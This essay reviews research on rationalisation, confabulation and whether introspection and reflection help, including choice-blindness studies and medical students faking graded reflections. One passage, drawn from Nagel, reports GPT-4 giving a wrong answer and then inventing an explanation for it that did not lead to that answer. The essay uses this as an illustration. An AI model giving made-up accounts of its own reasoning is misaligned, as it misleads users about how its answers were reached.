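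People can look for reasons after reaching a conclusion without doing anything wrong. Most people are sure that a surgeon must not kill an unwilling patient and use her organs to save five others, but they may have to search for a principle that explains why. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not count this search as rationalisation if the person has good grounds for trusting the intuition.

A simpler example is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Some people see at once that the ball costs five cents but need time to explain why it isn't ten. Wim De Neys, another commentator on Cushman, reports that good reasoners often deliberate to justify a correct intuition rather than to correct a mistaken one.

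### What a good argument leaves hidden

Even a conclusive reason can be a rationalisation, as the copied work sample shows. Schwitzgebel made the same point in 2007. The manager's fault lies in how she formed her view and why she still holds it.

What sustains a view can change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call it "basis shifting" when someone starts out biased, happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, and then relies on them. Suppose the manager learns that the candidate wrote the sample himself and the other person copied him. Her basis has shifted if she now reconsiders, but not if she keeps the rejection and starts looking for another objection.

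A past rationalisation can also affect honest reasoning later. After keeping the $20, Dana sees a man named Julio keep extra change in a café. She remembers deciding that keeping the money was fine in her own case, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is fine for him too. She has no stake in Julio's change, and her inference is reasonable given what she believes. To find the fault, she would have to re-examine her earlier decision about the newspaper seller.

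Where an argument came from may not matter if the argument is good. The structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, and other chemists could still test it. A research community may even benefit from stubborn advocates who give unpopular ideas their best defence. Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant both points, but doubt that moral and philosophical communities reliably filter out bad arguments, because quality is hard to judge in those fields and members may share the same biases.

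They also describe problems that remain when some of the arguments are good. Rationalisers tend to be overconfident, which is dangerous when they are deciding whether to convict a defendant. They are also hard to correct. Normally, a critic can change someone's mind by undermining that person's stated reasons. The personnel officer might show the manager that the errors appeared when the software converted the file. If the errors were the manager's real reason, she should reconsider. If dislike was the real reason, she will move on to the candidate's fit with the team. She has the same problem when she criticises herself, because she examines her stated reasons and not her dislike.

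Accusing others of rationalising also has drawbacks. People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, so two people who disagree may each decide that the other is rationalising and stop listening. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that a hasty accusation can itself be a rationalisation, since it gives the accuser an excuse to dismiss an opponent's view.

Some philosophers think rationalisation can have moral benefits despite these costs. Jefferson discusses an example from Jesse Summers in which a man gives money to a beggar out of fear but tells himself that he did it because people should help those in need. When he meets another needy person around the corner, he feels some pressure to give again or to find a relevant difference between the two cases, so his false account of his motive has made him more generous.

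Jefferson agrees that this can happen, but points out that the same pressure also strengthens bad principles. Someone who has excused herself by deciding that beggars waste money now has a reason to walk past the next one. So whether the false account improves her conduct depends on the principle she used to excuse herself.

### Cushman's argument that rationalisation is rational

Cushman defines rationalisation differently. In his sense, people rationalise when, after acting, they invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopt them. He asks why evolution would have produced a habit that seems to turn one mistake into several. His answer has four steps.

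The first premise is that people often act without reasoning. In Cushman's model, people reason by predicting the consequences of possible actions and choosing the one that best satisfies their desires. But they also act on instinct, habit, and social norms that they follow because doing so feels right.

The second premise is that these influences carry information. Natural selection shaped instincts, rewards and punishments shape habits, and cultural evolution shapes norms. These processes tend to preserve what works. An infant need not believe that heights are dangerous to pull back from a high edge, but the instinct exists because heights are dangerous.

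The third premise is that reasoning cannot use the information in this form. An instinct or norm prompts someone to do a particular thing in a particular situation, whereas reasoning requires beliefs and desires that can apply to new situations. Cushman's example comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women follow taboos against certain seafood, most of it toxic. A woman who only follows the taboo will avoid eating the seafood. If she comes to believe it is dangerous, she can also work out she should not feed it to a baby or a sick relative.

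The last premise is that people can recover the information by asking what would have made their action sensible. Cushman compares this to a calculation that scientists use in models of how people infer each other's thoughts. If *a* is an action, *b* a set of beliefs and *d* a set of desires, then by Bayes' rule:

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

A combination of beliefs and desires becomes more credible if it would explain the action well and was plausible to begin with. Suppose a woman who knows little about snakes thinks there is a 20% chance that they are dangerous and an 80% chance that they are harmless. She then jumps back from one. She would do this 90% of the time if she believed snakes were dangerous, and 10% of the time if she believed they were harmless. Multiplying each of these by its starting probability gives 0.18 and 0.08, so her confidence that snakes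 are dangerous should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the jump just as well, but it remains implausible because it was so implausible beforehand.

The calculation treats her jump as the result of a belief when it was instinctive. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". The woman is wrong about why she jumped, but she ends up with a true belief about snakes. He claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate the arithmetic, not that people do it. He concludes only that people gain more than they lose on average, over time.

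The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The manager also recoils when she reads the candidate's résumé. If she asks what would make her reaction sensible, "people from there are careless" is a good answer, and she may adopt it. This is the same inference as in the snake example, but here it turns a prejudice into a belief that she can apply to other candidates.

### Replies and concessions

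In a commentary on Cushman's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis object that he neglects the harmful kind of rationalisation, which they consider perhaps the central kind. Dana rationalises a judgement as well as an action. She starts before she leaves with the money, and by reasoning this way she gives herself permission to take it. It is hard to see what useful information she gets from an instinct or habit by deciding that the seller deserves his loss.

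Other commentators doubt that the benefit is accuracy. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, describe someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, for both conscious and unconscious reasons. She explains the choice by deciding that she is afraid of the river route. The next day, her new fear adds to her unconscious reluctance, so her aversion is again stronger than her conscious reasons can explain. She rationalises again and becomes more afraid. If this continues, she will end up terrified of a path she once mildly preferred to avoid.

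This argument assumes she tries to explain how strong her aversion is. If she only wants to explain why she took the road, the fear she adopted on the first day is enough, and she has no reason to increase it. So the problem affects only some versions of Cushman's theory.

Stanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which moral judgements changed factual beliefs. People persuaded to change their moral view of the death penalty also changed their view of how well it deters crime. In their own study, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. These people made their beliefs more coherent but not more accurate. Stanford and colleagues suggest that coherence is useful because it makes people predictable, and others prefer to cooperate with predictable partners.

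Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier's commentary on Cushman makes a related argument about reputation. People rationalise less when their actions are private, whereas an audience should make little difference if they rationalised mainly to improve their own decisions. In one experiment, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely, in line with what each culture approves of. These findings are better evidence for a social function than the dog-walking argument, though people could rationalise both for social purposes and to improve their decisions.

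Another objection is that the phenomenon is overstated. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, examines the experiments behind Cushman's claim that people "rationalize all the time". In one, researchers tricked participants into believing they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another, and participants then rated the supposed choice higher. The largest average change was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. In older, more famous studies, the changes were 11% to 13% of the scale. Stafford accepts that rationalisation exists, but argues that small shifts in ratings cannot show that it is pervasive or persistent.

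Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer add that people's stated reasons often do guide their judgements. In one of their studies, 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of those who said so explained that the man was not involved in the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% said pushing him would be wrong. Dahl and Waltzer also checked the research on the Fijian taboos and found that most of the mothers already believed the seafood was risky, so Cushman's example does not show women following a norm without knowing its point.

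In his response, Cushman accepts that "rationalisation" covers two things. He calls Dana's kind "self-serving" and the kind he meant to defend "self-benefitting". Self-serving rationalisation generally makes reasoning worse and self-benefitting rationalisation generally improves it, though both might use the same mental mechanisms. He also accepts that people rationalise before acting as well as afterwards, and that being predictable helps them cooperate. He suggests that "Self-Reflection Is Useful" might have been a better title for his original paper.

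Cushman is less willing to concede that the small effects count against his view. Experimenters usually trick people into random choices, so a sensible person should learn almost nothing from them. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, without knowing why, can learn more from that feeling. This is a fair explanation of the small effects, but it means that the experiments provide little support for the claim that rationalisation benefits the person who does it. Cushman agrees that researchers still need to find out how often this beneficial kind of rationalisation happens and how powerful it is.

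His concession removes much of the disagreement with Schwitzgebel and Ellis. An instinct that reliably detects danger is good evidence of danger, just as a manufacturer's interest is good evidence against its study. The woman who learns to fear snakes from her instinct is therefore not rationalising by their definition, because no distorting factor is involved. She has confabulated a reason for jumping, and the belief she gained happens to be true. This does not excuse Dana, because wanting the money gave her no evidence about whether she could keep it.

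The manager may struggle to tell a trained eye from a prejudice, because in both cases the candidate just strikes her as careless. Cushman expects people to ignore a reaction that they can easily dismiss as a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake, but he leaves open how they decide which reactions to trust. The manager could compare her first impressions of past applicants with how well they later did the job, but she has job performance records only for the people she hired.

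## Whether people know their reasons, and whether reflecting helps

If the manager could see by introspection why she rejected the candidate, she would not need performance records to tell whether she had relied on expertise or prejudice. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can identify the reasons for their choices. They usually change something that affects people's choices, without pointing it out, and then ask people why they chose as they did. Most people answer without hesitation, but many give the wrong reason.

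### Causes that people do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In the stocking experiment that Jefferson discusses, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

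In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Later the researchers asked them to name a detergent, expecting that the pair would make them think of Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

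People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to how moving readers found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause them. Such guesses are often correct.

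Most of these people were probably confabulating, since they had no favoured conclusion to defend. In another experiment, which comes closer to rationalisation, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warm or cold. Most who saw the cold version found his accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version liked it. The first group said that the accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent sound worse. But in the cold version the teacher was rigid and distrustful of his students, so the viewers already had a respectable reason to dislike him and did not need to blame the accent.

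Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accept that the word pairs may have been only one of several causes, in which case a student who mentioned her mother's detergent could have been partly right. Stafford adds that the shoppers were asked an impossible question, since no pair of stockings was the best, and that failing to report a cause does not prove that a person has no access to it.

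*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment was the wrong test of introspection, because it tested whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection, if it works, would reveal the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the knitting, saw no difference and settled on the last pair she looked at, without knowing why that pair appealed to her. This distinction allows that some introspection works, but it would not help the manager much, because she needs to know whether the candidate's background was a cause.

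### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed an effect of position only in the group as a whole, so any particular shopper might have had another reason for taking the right-hand pair. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to check individual explanations. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

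Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of 354 trials, and in at most 26% when every later sign of noticing is counted. Some explanations could only have been about the face they had not chosen. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. A few could only have been about the face they had chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones.

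The method also works on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the moral views people had just marked on it. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

Researchers have found this effect, called choice blindness, in many other settings, but participants may remember more than they say. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale and later showed them some of those ratings altered by three points. People failed to object in about 41% of these trials. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked for the original ratings, people gave the altered number in only 3% of trials.

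Perhaps some participants notice the switch and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), with 64 people in two computer experiments. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer later showed them the wrong picture in eight trials each. They objected to 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers then explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they identified 83% of the switches they had not objected to, and wrongly picked out very few pairs that had not been switched.

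Ten of the 41 participants never objected to a switched picture. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Participants' pupils widened more at switched pictures than at correct ones, even when the participants did not object, which suggests surprise.

The second experiment, which used black-and-white faces as in the original studies, gave weaker evidence that people notice switches they don't report. The 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that people had noticed 65% of unreported switches, but most of that figure comes from the colour photographs. Some people may also have worked out afterwards which pictures were wrong, without noticing at the time. And people using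 a computer can easily explain a wrong picture as a computer error, which they can't do when a person hands them a card.

Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people can confabulate, but weaker evidence of how often they do. A participant who believes she chose the dark-haired woman, and gives dark hair as her reason, is confabulating. A participant is not confabulating if she notices the switch and makes up a reason because the experimenter seems to want one, since she does not believe her own explanation. Neither participant is rationalising, because neither had a prior preference for the face she is defending.

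### Shifting standards and missing reasons

A 2002 experiment by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner is much closer to the manager's case. As Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe it, participants assessed college applicants with either high admission-test scores and mediocre school results, or the reverse. Photographs showed whether the applicants were Black or White. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate the Black applicants lower.

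The researchers then asked how important each criterion should be for admission. The prejudiced participants tended to call test scores more important than school results when the Black applicant's test scores were low, and less important when they were high. Participants who had scored low on prejudice did not do this.

This experiment gives the best evidence of rationalisation in this section. The participants' standards changed with race, but the reasons they gave did not mention it, which is the pattern Test B is meant to detect. The pattern appears only across the group, so we cannot tell from it whether any particular participant was rationalising. A few may have known that race was affecting their standards, in which case they were lying.

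Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a similar effect in professional philosophers. They gave the philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral dilemmas in different orders, then asked them to accept or reject general moral principles. The order affected the philosophers' judgements as much as anyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as the others to endorse principles that fitted the judgements they had just made.

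In a 2015 study, the two researchers encouraged participants to slow down and think carefully. Even self-described experts on these dilemmas, more than 90% of whom had doctorates in philosophy, were influenced in the same way by the order and wording of the dilemmas. Schwitzgebel described this result in reply to a reader of a blog post he had written with Ellis.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis rightly put the word "rationalize" in quotation marks when they describe these studies. The order of the dilemmas is no evidence about morality, so it certainly distorted the philosophers' judgements. But a philosopher who then looks for a principle that fits her judgements is doing what Rawls recommends. She may search honestly from a distorted starting point, as Dana did when she excused Julio for keeping his extra change. To show rationalisation, the researchers would need evidence that the order also made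 the philosophers less critical of the principle. The studies do show that expertise and careful thought failed to remove the distortion.

In Jonathan Haidt's studies of "moral dumbfounding", participants read about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of birth control, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most participants say it was wrong. A participant might first mention birth defects, then switch to damage to the relationship when the interviewer points out the birth control. After several such exchanges, some admit that they cannot explain why it was wrong but insist that it was.

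Haidt argues that disgust produces the judgement and the reasons come later. If so, the early answers could be rationalisations, since disgust is poor evidence that an act is wrong. The final admission is not a rationalisation, because the person has stopped offering reasons.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this interpretation in 2015. They argued that many participants do not believe the story's assurances that no harm was done. A participant who thinks such a secret will probably damage a family still has that reason after the interviewer repeats the assurances. She may look dumbfounded only because the interviewer does not accept her reason. For these participants, the experiment shows neither rationalisation nor confabulation.

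### When a prior belief looks like a motive

Many papers on motivated reasoning report experiments in which people with opposing views treat the same evidence differently, and conclude that each side is protecting the answer it likes. But the two sides also expect different things to be true, which could explain the difference. For example, a reader who doubts a study by ice cream manufacturers has good reason to be harder to convince than other people.

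The best-known dispute about this concerns an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2013. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table was about a cream for treating a skin rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better less often for people who used the cream (223 of 298, or 75%) than for those who did not (107 of 128, or 84%). The cream looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers interpreted the results correctly more often.

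In another version, the rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Skill with numbers now helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy", and suggested that people use their skill to defend the position of their political group.

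A prior belief could produce the same result. Suppose a numerate woman believes, for decent reasons, that gun bans reduce crime. If the table seems to support this, she moves on. If it seems to show the opposite, she suspects a mistake, does the division and finds the correct answer. People also check a restaurant bill when the total looks strange. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that such experiments usually cannot separate political motives from prior beliefs, because the two are correlated. Attempts to replicate the numeracy finding have also had mixed results.

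Prior beliefs do not excuse every error. Kahan's participants had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, so anyone who misread it made a mistake, however reasonable her expectations. A prior belief may also have a bad source. One of Hodson's prejudiced participants could say that she expected the Black applicant to be weak and so trusted whichever criterion confirmed it. That would explain her shifting standards without any wish to reject the applicant, but we would then have to ask what grounds she had for that expectation. To separate the effects of motives and beliefs, researchers need to study people who want one answer but expect another, such as patients who hope that a treatment works but doubt that it does.

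### Kornblith's case against reflection

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith bases his doubts about reflection on psychological findings of this kind. His argument, which Nagel quotes at length, has three premises:

1. When people reflect on why they believe something, they do not see the causes of their belief. They infer some likely reasons and feel as if they had observed them.
2. Reflection mostly ratifies what people already believed.
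3. It makes them more confident.

Kornblith concludes that reflection seldom improves accuracy and tends to leave people "more self-satisfied, even if no more accurate". He sometimes makes the milder claim that reflection can make beliefs better or worse, but elsewhere he says that self-examination "fails utterly" to find the errors people make without reflecting.

The first premise is too general. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In some studies, people made 100 choices between rental homes or between films. The options differed in nine respects, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they worked out from the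 choices.

The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers asked 147 specialists in decision-making to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

People might have worked out their weights afterwards by thinking back over their choices. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though they were paid for accuracy and the original participants were not. So people seem to know something about their own choices that an attentive outsider cannot infer.

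These conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that such instructions might help. The nine features were in plain view, and people had good reason to consider them. Nobody tested whether participants knew about an influence they had not intended, such as the position of the stockings. The manager could probably report quite accurately how much weight she gives to experience and references, and still miss the effect of the candidate's background.

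She also could not rely on her feeling that she knows herself well. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight did not predict it.

Kornblith's second premise has more support. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, which found that people's tendency to favour their own side is largely independent of intelligence. More knowledgeable people also have more facts to draw on when they defend a view. But people do sometimes change their minds against their own interests. Some philosophers have accepted Peter Singer's argument that they should give most of their money to charity, although presumably few of them wanted to.

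But a high rate of ratification does not settle how useful reflection is. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, and let *p* be the share of someone's answers that are right before she reflects. Let *c* be the chance that reflection corrects a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. Afterwards, the share of right answers is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*

Suppose 80% of a person's answers are right at first, and reflection corrects 10% of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the right ones. Her accuracy rises to 81.2%, even though she keeps 97.2% of her original answers. If reflection spoils 3% of the right ones instead, her accuracy falls to 79.6%. For someone who starts at 80%, reflection helps only if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. So reflection can be worthwhile even when it leaves nearly every answer unchanged, but someone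 who is already reliable must be quite good at telling her wrong answers from her right ones to gain from it.

How well people notice their mistakes depends on how they reflect. Nagel discusses puzzles in which a tempting answer breaks a simple rule. In one, people read about Linda, who sounds like a typical feminist, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller at all. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

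Twenty minutes of teaching in the relevant rules of logic or probability did not help people with such problems, presumably because they already knew the rules. Training them to resist the tempting answer helped a lot. In another study, simply telling online participants to think step by step made no significant difference. Being told to reflect therefore seems to help much less than knowing which answer to distrust. The manager would be more likely to find her mistake if someone warned her about prejudice against the candidate's region than if someone asked her to think again.

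There is also good evidence for the third premise, though with an important qualification. In some studies, people who thought themselves least biased were more biased than the rest. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how self-examination can make this worse. Someone looks for bias in her reasoning, finds none because the bias works outside her awareness, and then trusts her judgement more. In the choice blindness experiment, people were as certain when explaining why they had chosen a face they had not in fact chosen as when explaining a real choice.

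But added confidence is a fault only if it goes beyond the evidence. Morris and colleagues note that people's confidence in their choices often tracks how good those choices are. The manager should be more confident if she reopens the work sample and finds the errors she remembered, but she learns very little if she only searches her conscience and finds no prejudice.

So Kornblith is largely right about people who examine a snap judgement alone, by asking themselves why they made it. His premises fit less well when someone deliberately weighed the reasons she gives, or when she goes back to the evidence instead of introspecting.

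### Steps taken and steps invented

Nagel accepts much of the evidence that Kornblith uses, but finds it puzzling that reflection should fall so far short of what it seems to offer if, as he insists, it is an ordinary mental process. She argues that it works well under some conditions and badly under others. Someone who has just reached an answer by explicit steps can remember and report them, so the resulting account is more than confabulation. Someone who reached the answer in one leap has no steps to remember and, when asked for reasons, looks for a series of steps that would lead to it. If the answer was a random mistake, no sound series exists.

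She illustrates this with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. She asked it how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. The tournament has six teams, each with 15 players, a coach and a timekeeper, plus three referees and five organisers. Players eat three slices each, everyone else eats two, and a pizza has eight slices.

GPT-4 showed its working without being asked to. It counted 110 people, of whom 90 were players. It calculated that the players would eat 270 slices and the others 40, for a total of 310 slices, or 38.75 pizzas, and answered 39. When Nagel asked how it had arrived at 39, it repeated these steps with a little more detail.

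She then gave it the same problem but told it to answer in one short sentence. It answered 61. When she asked how it had arrived at 61, it gave a calculation in which the coaches and timekeepers also ate three slices each, which came to 41 pizzas. It called that a mistake, repeated the same calculation as a correction, added 23 pizzas for slices it claimed to have left out, and finished at 64. Nothing in the explanation led to 61, and 64 was further from the correct answer than 61 was.

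GPT-4 got the problem wrong without the written steps, which suggests that they helped to produce the correct answer. The first explanation therefore identified some real causes, though it left out the model's training and internal activity. The wrong answer also seems to have made the later reasoning worse. Two conversations with one old model cannot show how often this happens or how current systems behave. But the example illustrates Nagel's distinction and shows why the same request for reasons can produce a report in one case and an invention in the other.

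If the manager compared the candidate's sample with a list of requirements and made notes, she can later report those steps. If she formed her view from the first line of the résumé, she has no such steps to report, however long she reflects. Even if she followed those steps, her dislike may have influenced which errors she looked for, and her notes will not show that.

### Arguing with other people

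Nagel also argues that Kornblith is wrong to judge reflection only by what it does for the person reflecting. When someone spells out her reasons, other people can learn from the good ones and correct the bad ones. This can happen even if she began by defending a mistake, and even if the reasons she gives are not her actual reasons.

She takes this idea from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning is suited mainly to arguing with other people. They say people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments but quite rigorous when they evaluate someone else's, especially if they disagree with the conclusion. If each side makes its own case and examines the other's, no individual has to be balanced. One-sidedness becomes a serious problem mainly when people reason alone or only with those who agree with them.

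The best support comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A alone, or A and 4. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 can't help, since the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

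David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 students in 1998. It was solved by 9% of the 32 students who worked alone and 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. A group of that size has roughly a 40% chance of including someone who could solve the puzzle alone, so about 40% of groups would have succeeded if each had adopted the answer of any such member. This estimate is rough because so few people worked alone, but the gap suggests that discussion did more than spread existing answers. As Nagel points out, groups did well even when their members began by arguing over which of two wrong answers was right.

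People can check the answer to the selection task once someone explains it, but they can't check in the same way whether a candidate will fit into a team, so a mistaken majority has less reason to change its mind. Groups also need real disagreement. Nagel warns that like-minded people on social media pile up arguments for their own side and mock a caricature of the other. If the manager's colleagues share her view of the candidate's region, meeting with them will probably make her more confident but not more accurate.

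Organisations often make people justify their decisions to try to get some of the benefits of argument. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this in 1999 and found that people generally judge more accurately when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they have already decided. Nagel suggests that people who know in advance may do better partly because they work in steps they can later report.

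Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they do not know their audience's views. When they do know, they tend to move towards those views, which takes less effort than examining their own. The personnel office asked the manager for her page only after she had rejected the candidate, so she already had a decision to defend. The office would have been more likely to improve her judgement if it had told her, before she opened the file, that someone whose opinion she did not know would question her about her decision.

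## Performed reflection in people

People tend to move towards the views of an audience they know, and students in medicine and nursing often know what their teachers hope to read. Their schools require them to write reflections on their work with patients, and many schools grade these. In *The reflective zombie*, De la Croix and Veen (2018) imagine two third-year medical students, one who reflects and one who only pretends to. The two have the same IQ, grades and score on a questionnaire about reflective skills, and teachers like them both. They hand in identical reflective reports, and each gets an A−.

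The name "reflective zombie" comes from David Chalmers's "philosophical zombie", an exact physical copy of a person but without consciousness. A marker who has only the report and the questionnaire cannot tell which student is the reflective zombie. Both students would agree with a questionnaire item such as "I take a close look at my own habits of thinking".

De la Croix and Veen also compare reflection to a headache. Nobody can tell another person that her head does not hurt, so they ask who could deny that a student has reflected. Chalmers's zombie thought experiment does not support going that far. The zombie behaves exactly like the person it copies, so no observation could expose it, whereas the pretending student matches her classmate only in what she writes.

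Suppose both students wrote that they had interrupted a frightened patient and would let the next one finish. Because deep reflection carries over into conduct, a month later the one who reflected may listen while the other still interrupts. But their conduct need not differ, since the pretender may have been a good listener all along. De la Croix and Veen think a teacher could probably tell the two apart after ten minutes of conversation, but they offer no test of this.

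### How schools grade reflection

At Imperial College London, second-year medical students write a four-part reflection on a clinical experience and discuss it in a small group, and a facilitator signs them off. At the University of Ottawa, medical students post reflections to a physician coach over four years, and the coach replies. Other schools mark the reflections. *Sea monsters & whirlpools* (Hodges, 2015) describes a teacher who told medical students to write down a problem or lapse from their week, reflect on it and hand it in for marking. Hodges compares this to confession, with the teacher as the priest.

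Teachers who give marks often use a rubric, a table of criteria with a description of each level. One of the best known is REFLECT, which Wald and colleagues published in 2012. A rater scores the text on five criteria, each with four levels: "non-reflective", "introspective", "reflective" and "critically reflective". At the top level, the rater can also note whether the writer confirmed an existing view or changed it. So REFLECT at least leaves room for a student who examines her conduct and finds nothing wrong with it. De la Croix and Veen think medical education tends to overlook such students.

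Grierson, Winemaker and colleagues (2020), in *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity*, tested whether different raters would give the same text the same level. Five experienced teachers at McMaster University in Canada attended a two-hour workshop on the rubric, then rated 30 pieces, half by first-year students and half by practising family doctors, with two raters for each piece. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor.

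| What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How far the writing goes beyond habit towards critical reflection | 0.368 |
| The writer's presence in the text | 0.367 |
| Description of the troubling issue | 0.452 |
| Attention to the writer's own and others' emotions | 0.350 |
| Analysis and the meaning the writer draws | 0.384 |
| The piece as a whole | 0.448 |

Wald and colleagues had reported an agreement of 0.632, with results between 0.376 and 0.748 as they developed the rubric. Grierson and colleagues suspect that the original raters had come to share an understanding of the criteria by repeatedly using and discussing them, and that a two-hour workshop could not reproduce this. Grierson and colleagues' sample was small, so the true agreement for whole pieces could plausibly be between 0.22 and 0.63.

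Raters can agree much more closely than this. *Empowering Medical Education* reports an agreement of 0.967 between two faculty members who graded students' reflections independently. But agreement only shows that raters see the same things in the text. If every marker gave both of de la Croix and Veen's students an A−, the rubric would be perfectly reliable but would not distinguish between the two students.

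Students can also learn from a rubric what to write. *Learning to care* describes a scheme for essays about meeting patients in palliative care. The lowest level is an unfocused account of the meeting. At the highest, called "committed reflection", students discuss what they learned and how they feel they have changed. A student who knows this can write that the meeting changed her even if it did not.

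### Honesty under grading

Students say they perform reflection. Birden and Usherwood (2013) held five focus groups with 40 Australian medical students about how their schools taught professionalism, and took their title, *They liked it if you said you cried*, from a remark about what markers reward. In a letter responding to the article, Owen (2014) wrote that students learn by trial and error which style and content earn good marks, then write for the marks "regardless of how factual, or otherwise, such writing might be".

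In *Medical students' honesty in summative reflective writing*, Truykov reviewed ten papers, seven of them original research and three expert opinion. Truykov found that students "game the system" by tailoring their reflections to the criteria, although one paper held that they are honest. In *To be or not to be a facilitator of reflective learning*, a few teachers of Thai medical students suspected students of making up their stories, and one teacher found those students very difficult to guide.

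It is hard to say how common this is. Genua (2019), in *The Relationship Between the Grading of Reflective Journals and Student Honesty*, invited about 1,249 nursing students in the American Midwest to complete an anonymous survey, and 53 did. Of these, 30 said they had always been honest in their reflective journals, 16 said they had not, and 7 did not answer. Genua also cites an earlier survey of 34 students in which 68% said they were at least 80% truthful about their experiences. Students who lie in their journals may also lie in surveys or not reply to them, so these figures could easily overstate honesty.

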